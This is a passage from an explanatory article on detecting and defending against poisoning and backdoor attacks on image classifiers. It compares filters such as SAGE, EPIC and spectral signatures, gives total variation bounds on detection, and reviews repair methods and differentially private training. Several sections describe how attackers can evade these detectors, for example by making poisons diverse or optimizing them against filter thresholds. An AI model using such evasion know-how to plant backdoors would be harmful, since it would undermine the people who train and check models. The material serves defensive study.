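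Ordinary influence estimates tend to be too low for clean-label poisons, because images with a low loss have short gradients. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) corrects this by dividing out the gradient's length, so that only its direction counts. Suppose a poison's gradient has length 0.028 and a cosine of 0.1 with the otter's gradient, while the gradient of a clean but difficult labrador photo has length 0.7 and a cosine of 0.02. The clean photo looks five times as influential as the poison when length counts, and using direction alone reverses that ratio.

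The defender could test the images that influence identifies as suspects by removing them, retraining, and checking whether the model still misclassifies the otter. That would confirm only the group as a whole, which might include some clean labradors. The method also works only after somebody has noticed the wrong answer on that one photo. The 2022 paper tries to find the target without waiting for that, by searching for inputs that depend on unusually influential groups of training images.

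A defender could also make her own poisons, since the code for these attacks is public, but they would have a different target and perhaps a different base class from the attacker's. In the SAGE tests, the verified poisons always came from the same attack on the same dataset as the poisons the filter had to find, so it is unknown whether a defender's own poisons would work as well.

The defender also has to correctly identify the clean images. Zeng and colleagues found that such mistakes can ruin other defences. When eight of the 1,000 trusted images used by one backdoor-removal method were poisons, the attack's success rate rose from 12.58% to 81.82%. The SAGE researchers acknowledge that they didn't test what happens if a poison gets into their clean set.

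The formula gives a rough answer if we assume all poisons are equally similar to each other. With two verified poisons and τ = 13, wrongly marking one poison as clean raises the required similarity gap from 0.18 to 0.23. With two wrongly marked, a poison matches as many "clean" examples as poisoned ones, so its score can never reach 0.5 and SAGE removes none of the poisons. If a tenth of the labradors are poisons and she picks her two clean labradors at random without checking, there is a 19% chance that at least one is a poison and a 1% chance that both are.

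### Attackers who expect these methods

An attacker who knows about EPIC would want the gradients of the effective poisons to cluster, so that none is isolated. Yang and colleagues expect that this would take too much computation and would probably weaken the attack. They say that starting from similar base images doesn't produce the clusters, though a better choice of base images might.

SAGE relies on poisons resembling each other, so an attacker would instead want to make them as different from one another as possible, though each would then have less effect. The SAGE paper describes this as the most serious threat to the method but doesn't test it. EPIC measures similarity in the victim's gradients and SAGE measures it in the features of a separate network, so an attacker might be able to make poisons that are similar in the first and different in the second, but nobody seems to have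 tried.

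## Limits on detection: overlap, poisoning rate and what a failed filter proves

Against gradient matching on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16, an outlier filter in the victim's feature space did barely better than random removal, while *SAGE* found 96% of the poisons. A simple inequality helps explain the difference. It bounds how well any filter can do by how much the poisons and clean points overlap in the quantity the filter measures.

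### The most a filter can do

Suppose poisons are random draws from a distribution P and clean points are random draws from a distribution Q. A filter removes every point that falls in some set A. Its true positive rate is then P(A), the probability that a poison falls in A, and its false positive rate is Q(A), the probability that a clean point does.

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set:

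TV(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The filter's own set is one of the sets in that maximum, so

true positive rate − false positive rate = P(A) − Q(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

If the distance is 0, no filter beats random removal. If it is 1, there is a filter that removes every poison and no clean points. The invented example below uses a score with three possible values.

| Score | Share of clean images | Share of poisons |
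|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| High | 20% | 40% |

The total variation distance between the scores of poisoned and clean images is 20 points. A filter that removes the images with high scores catches 40% of the poisons and 20% of the clean images. If it also removes those with medium scores, it catches 70% and 50%, so the gap is still 20 points. The article *Who Wrote This?* (2026) makes the same point about detecting AI-written text, where moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other but can't remove the overlap.

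The bound is loose when the defender wants few false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1%, it allows a true positive rate of up to 21%. But in this example a high score is only twice as common among poisons as among clean images, so a filter that removes 1% of the clean images can remove at most 2% of the poisons.

### What a failed filter shows

Most filters reduce a photo to a single score, and the bound then applies to the distributions of that score. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), which is about monitoring AI agents, states the bound in this form for a detector that sees only some representation of what happened. Very different photos can have the same score, so the score distributions can be much closer together than the photo distributions. They can never be farther apart, because every set of scores corresponds to a set of photos.

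A filter's measured gap is therefore a lower limit, apart from sampling error, on how much the poisons and the clean photos differ, but a small gap puts no upper limit on that difference. The gap was at most 5.6 points for the outlier filter that Geiping and colleagues tested, and about 95 points for SAGE at the same ε. Even if every clean image that SAGE removed came from the poisoned class, its gap within that class would be about 87 points. So gradient-matching poisons at ε = 16 differ greatly from clean photos, and the outlier filter's score discards almost all of that difference.

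A defender may not always be able to build the better filter, because the total variation distance describes the best rule that exists, whether or not the defender can find it. SAGE needed two confirmed poisons to find a good one.

A failed filter doesn't always show that the poisons and clean points overlap in its own score, either. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of which were poisons. The filter flagged 135 images, and for most pairs of classes none of them was a poison. The paper attributes this to the poisons being hardly separated from the clean images, but with no separation at all, the filter would have caught about 17 poisons by chance.

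The filter found none of the poisons, which suggests that their scores were unusually ordinary, lower than those of many clean images. Its false positive rate in those tests was about 19% and its true positive rate was zero, so the total variation distance between the clean and poison score distributions was at least about 0.19. The defender was looking for high scores, but the poisons had low ones. The frequency detector had a similar problem with the smooth backdoor trigger, where its AUROC of 0.32 means it usually ranked triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones.

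### A successful attack must change the training set

The same inequality also applies to whole training sets, where it limits the attacker. Suppose that models trained on poisoned sets call the otter photo a labrador 90% of the time, and that models trained on clean sets do so 1% of the time. The distributions of poisoned and clean training sets must then be at least 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89 apart in total variation. *Distributed Channel Synthesis* (2012), an information theory paper, gives the general result that the average of any bounded quantity is nearly the same under two distributions that are close in total variation.

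Every successful attack is detectable in principle, because the defender could train a model on the data and check how it classifies the attacker's target photo. In practice, she doesn't know which photo to check.

The difference between the sets can be spread over many poisons. If the attacker changes only one training image, that image's distribution must be at least 0.89 away from that of clean images. Single feature-collision poisons fit this, because each one is next to its target in feature space. If the attacker makes 500 poisons independently of each other, the distance between the sets is at most 500 times the distance for one poison, so each poison could be as little as 0.0018 from clean.

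Attackers who coordinate their poisons can do even better against filters that score each image separately. As an extreme example, suppose an attacker picks one labrador photo at random and adds 500 copies of it. Every copy is an ordinary labrador photo, so these filters can do no better than chance. A filter that compares images would find the copies immediately. Deep k-NN, EPIC and SAGE all compare images, so the limit on scoring images separately doesn't apply to them.

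### A hundred poisons among a million examples

The bound doesn't account for the number of poisons, but a filter's usefulness depends on it. Suppose a training set has a million examples, 100 of which are poisons, and a filter catches 90% of the poisons and wrongly removes 1% of the clean data. The gap between these rates is an excellent 89 points, but the filter removes 90 poisons and 9,999 clean examples, so fewer than one in a hundred of the removed examples is a poison. The table shows the same filter with other numbers of poisons.

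| Poisons in a million examples | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |

In the first row, for half of the removed examples to be poisons, the filter could wrongly remove only about one clean example in 11,000.

If the defender only wants a safer model, losing 1% of her clean data may do little harm, although most of the lost examples will be unusual and some of those may be useful. If she wants confirmed poisons, for example to use with SAGE, she would have to check about 112 flagged examples for each poison she finds.

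By counting the flagged examples, a defender could detect a large attack but probably not a small one. With no attack, she would expect 10,000 flagged examples, give or take about 100 by chance. With 100 poisons, she would expect 10,089, which is within that normal range. With 10,000 poisons, she would expect 18,900, which is far outside it.

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) cites a general result that two distributions at distance δ can be told apart with on the order of 1/δ² independent samples. If poisons make up a share p of the data and are at distance d from clean examples, the poisoned data as a whole is at distance p × d from clean data. Making poisons 100 times rarer therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by 10,000. With d = 0.89, the defender needs about 13,000 examples when 1% of the data is poisoned and about 126 million when 0.01% is. These figures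 are rough and assume that the defender knows both distributions. A score with fewer false alarms would need fewer examples.

### Poisons designed to pass five filters

The discussion so far treats the poisons as fixed, but an attacker can choose them with the filter in mind. Koh and colleagues did this against a linear classifier and the five filters mentioned earlier. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 3% to 24% on Enron, a set of about 4,100 spam and ordinary emails, and from 12% to 29% on a set of film reviews. None of the earlier attacks they tried got past these filters.

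The attacks used two ideas. One was to concentrate the poisons in a few places, which gives each one close neighbours and makes the model more likely to fit them, lowering their loss. The other was to treat the filters' thresholds as limits while searching for damaging points, so that the poisons stay within those limits.

These poisons aren't clean-label, because the search for them started from real examples with flipped labels. The attacker wanted to raise the overall error and knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. The results show that a group of points can pass five filters and still do a lot of damage, but they don't show that a correctly labelled photo could do the same to a deep network.

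The poisons were also quite detectable. Koh and colleagues prove that for this kind of classifier, an attacker can do as much with two distinct points, one per class and copied as often as needed, as with a more varied set of poisons. A filter that looks for repeated examples would catch such an attack, though they point out that the attacker could add a little noise to each copy.

On the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, one of the attacks hardly changed the error. Earlier work had proved that two of the filters, used together, limit the damage on this task whatever poisons the attacker adds at these rates. The filters don't have to recognise every poison, because the poisons that get through can't do much harm.

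### A proof that one signal can vanish

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, proves that some poisons stay effective while the signal he studies disappears. He uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts a value for a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. In the main case, the similarity between inputs x and x′ is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), which is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant ℓ.

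The attacker adds m poisons with the same wrong label y, all at nearly the same position, at a distance r from the test input that the attacker wants to control. The poisons change the prediction on that input by

Δ = exp(−r²/2ℓ²) · y · m/(c + m)

where c is a constant that grows with the amount of regularisation. The signal is a measure of how sharply the loss curves as the input changes. The poisons add a spike to this curvature of size

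(r²/ℓ⁴) · Δ²

If r is much smaller than ℓ, the poisons have almost their full effect on the prediction, but the spike is close to zero. Here is an invented example with 90 poisons, c = 10, ℓ = 1 and y = 1.

| Distance r | Change in the prediction | Curvature spike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00008 |

The spike vanishes because the similarity function is flat at its peak. An input almost on top of the poisons gets a strong push, but moving it slightly in any direction hardly changes that push. A linear model has no flat peak, so the spike doesn't vanish in this way.

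The proof makes several assumptions:

- The model is kernel ridge regression with squared loss, which Granziol uses as a stand-in for very wide neural networks.
- The poisons form a tight cluster, and they dominate the change at the input the attacker wants to control.
- The poisons are mislabelled, and the attack uses a trigger.

Granziol's "spectral" signal comes from the curvature of the trained model's loss, whereas the spectral signatures filter that Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) introduced in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* measures how the training images vary in feature space. Granziol's proof that the poisons are undetectable applies only to the curvature.

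Other scores might do well under the same conditions. A small r means the poisons lie close to the input they are meant to affect, much as a feature-collision poison lies close to its target. If that input is surrounded by images of another class, a filter that compares neighbours' labels could find the poisons, as Deep k-NN did with feature collision.

Granziol also tested trigger attacks on 110-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As he increased the share of poisons, the attack began to work before the curvature lined up with the trigger, which agrees with the theory. He also reports anecdotally that a trigger that warps the image slightly is harder for people to see but easier to detect from the curvature.

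### Detectability and the number of poisons

In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Lukas and Kerschbaum measured how detection changes with the number of poisons. Their detector checks a trained model for a backdoor and doesn't examine the training set.

The defender uses a small set of trusted images to make a repaired copy of the suspect model. She then searches for a pattern that, when added to an image, makes the suspect model predict a certain class but leaves the repaired copy's answer correct. If she finds a pattern that does this reliably, the suspect model probably has a backdoor. The AUROC in the table compares backdoored models with clean ones. The trigger in every row is a small patch.

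| Dataset and label on the poisons | Poisons | Attack success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wrong label | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, wrong label | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, correct label | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, wrong label | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, wrong label | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

In Lukas and Kerschbaum's experiments, more poisons made the attack both more successful and easier to detect. The clean-label version needed 150 times as many poisons for a similar success rate on CIFAR-10, and the resulting models were easier to detect. The ImageNet figures are rough, because they trained only a few models for each setting.

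If the attacker adds 50 of the poisons from the first row to CIFAR-10 and a filter catches 90% of them, the remaining five might still be enough for the attack to succeed more than half the time.

The pattern has exceptions. On ImageNet, a clean-label backdoor with an adversarially designed trigger succeeded 46% of the time with a detection AUROC of only 0.55, even though the training set contained 50 copies of each of its 500 poisons. The numbers also don't apply to feature collision or gradient matching. Those attacks have no trigger, so the defender's search for one would probably find nothing, however many poisons there were.

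There is some evidence of the same pattern for filters that examine the training set. *CatBack* (2025), which describes a backdoor attack on tabular data, reports that its attack evaded spectral signatures at lower poisoning rates. But adding poisons can also help the attacker, as it did against the centroid filter.

### Limiting what each example can do

A defender can also leave the poisons in the data and train in a way that limits how much any single example can affect the model. The best-known method is differentially private training, which shortens long gradients and adds random noise to them. In its strictest form, differential privacy guarantees that changing one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor.

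Suppose that this factor is 1.01 and that clean models call the otter photo a labrador once in 1,000 training runs. One poison could raise this rate to at most 1.01 in 1,000. With 500 poisons, the factor applies 500 times, and 1.01 to the power of 500 is about 145, so the limit rises to about 145 in 1,000. The guarantee holds whatever the poisons look like. It is strongest when there are only a few poisons, which is when the low base rate makes filters least useful. To protect against hundreds of poisons, the defender needs a factor much closer to 1, which requires more noise.

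As described earlier, when Geiping and colleagues used this defence with enough noise to get the success rate of gradient matching below 15%, accuracy fell by more than 20 points. They clipped whole batches, so a method that clips each image's gradient separately might need less noise for the same protection.

*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) reports a similar result for a newer attack, which targets a physical object that may look different from one photo to the next. Private training stopped the attack but greatly reduced the model's accuracy. EPIC reduced accuracy less, but the attack still affected 20% of the photos of the target. Two simple changes to the training images also made the poisons ineffective. One was JPEG compression, and the other, storing pixel values less precisely, reduced accuracy less.

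Other recent methods lose less accuracy, at least in the tests their designers ran. Adding noise to the images instead of the gradients, as in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, lowered accuracy by about two points, but it doesn't provide a guarantee like that of differential privacy.

Granziol's defence adds a penalty to the training loss when small changes to the input would change the loss a lot. He proves that in kernel regression, a stronger penalty always makes the model fit its training data less well. The table shows results for deep networks when 2% of the data was poisoned with a mislabelled trigger. Each cell gives test accuracy, then attack success rate.

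| Length of training | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 epochs | 80.85%, 82.10% | 79.18%, 71.96% | 75.17%, 6.63% |
| 450 epochs | 84.19%, 88.18% | 82.28%, 81.99% | 79.05%, 70.68% |

With 90 epochs, switching from the weak to the strong penalty lowered accuracy by 5.7 points and stopped most attacks. Training for longer recovered 3.9 of those points, but the attack then succeeded 70.68% of the time. The strongest penalty in the table therefore protected the model only when training was short, which doesn't support Granziol's claim to have produced the first networks immune to data poisoning.

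Lukas and Kerschbaum's method repairs a model after training, using a small set of trusted images. It pushes the model's internal representations away from their poisoned state while keeping its accuracy on the trusted images. With 1% of CIFAR-10 as trusted data, it reduced the success rate of each of the six backdoor attacks in their main comparison to 4% or less. One of these was a clean-label attack that had succeeded 98% of the time.

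The repair lowered accuracy by at most two points, partly because they stopped it whenever the drop exceeded that. Larger models were harder to repair. For CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, removing a backdoor completely sometimes lowered accuracy by up to eight points. They didn't test the method on attacks without a trigger, so it is unknown whether the same repair would make a model classify the otter photo as an otter again.
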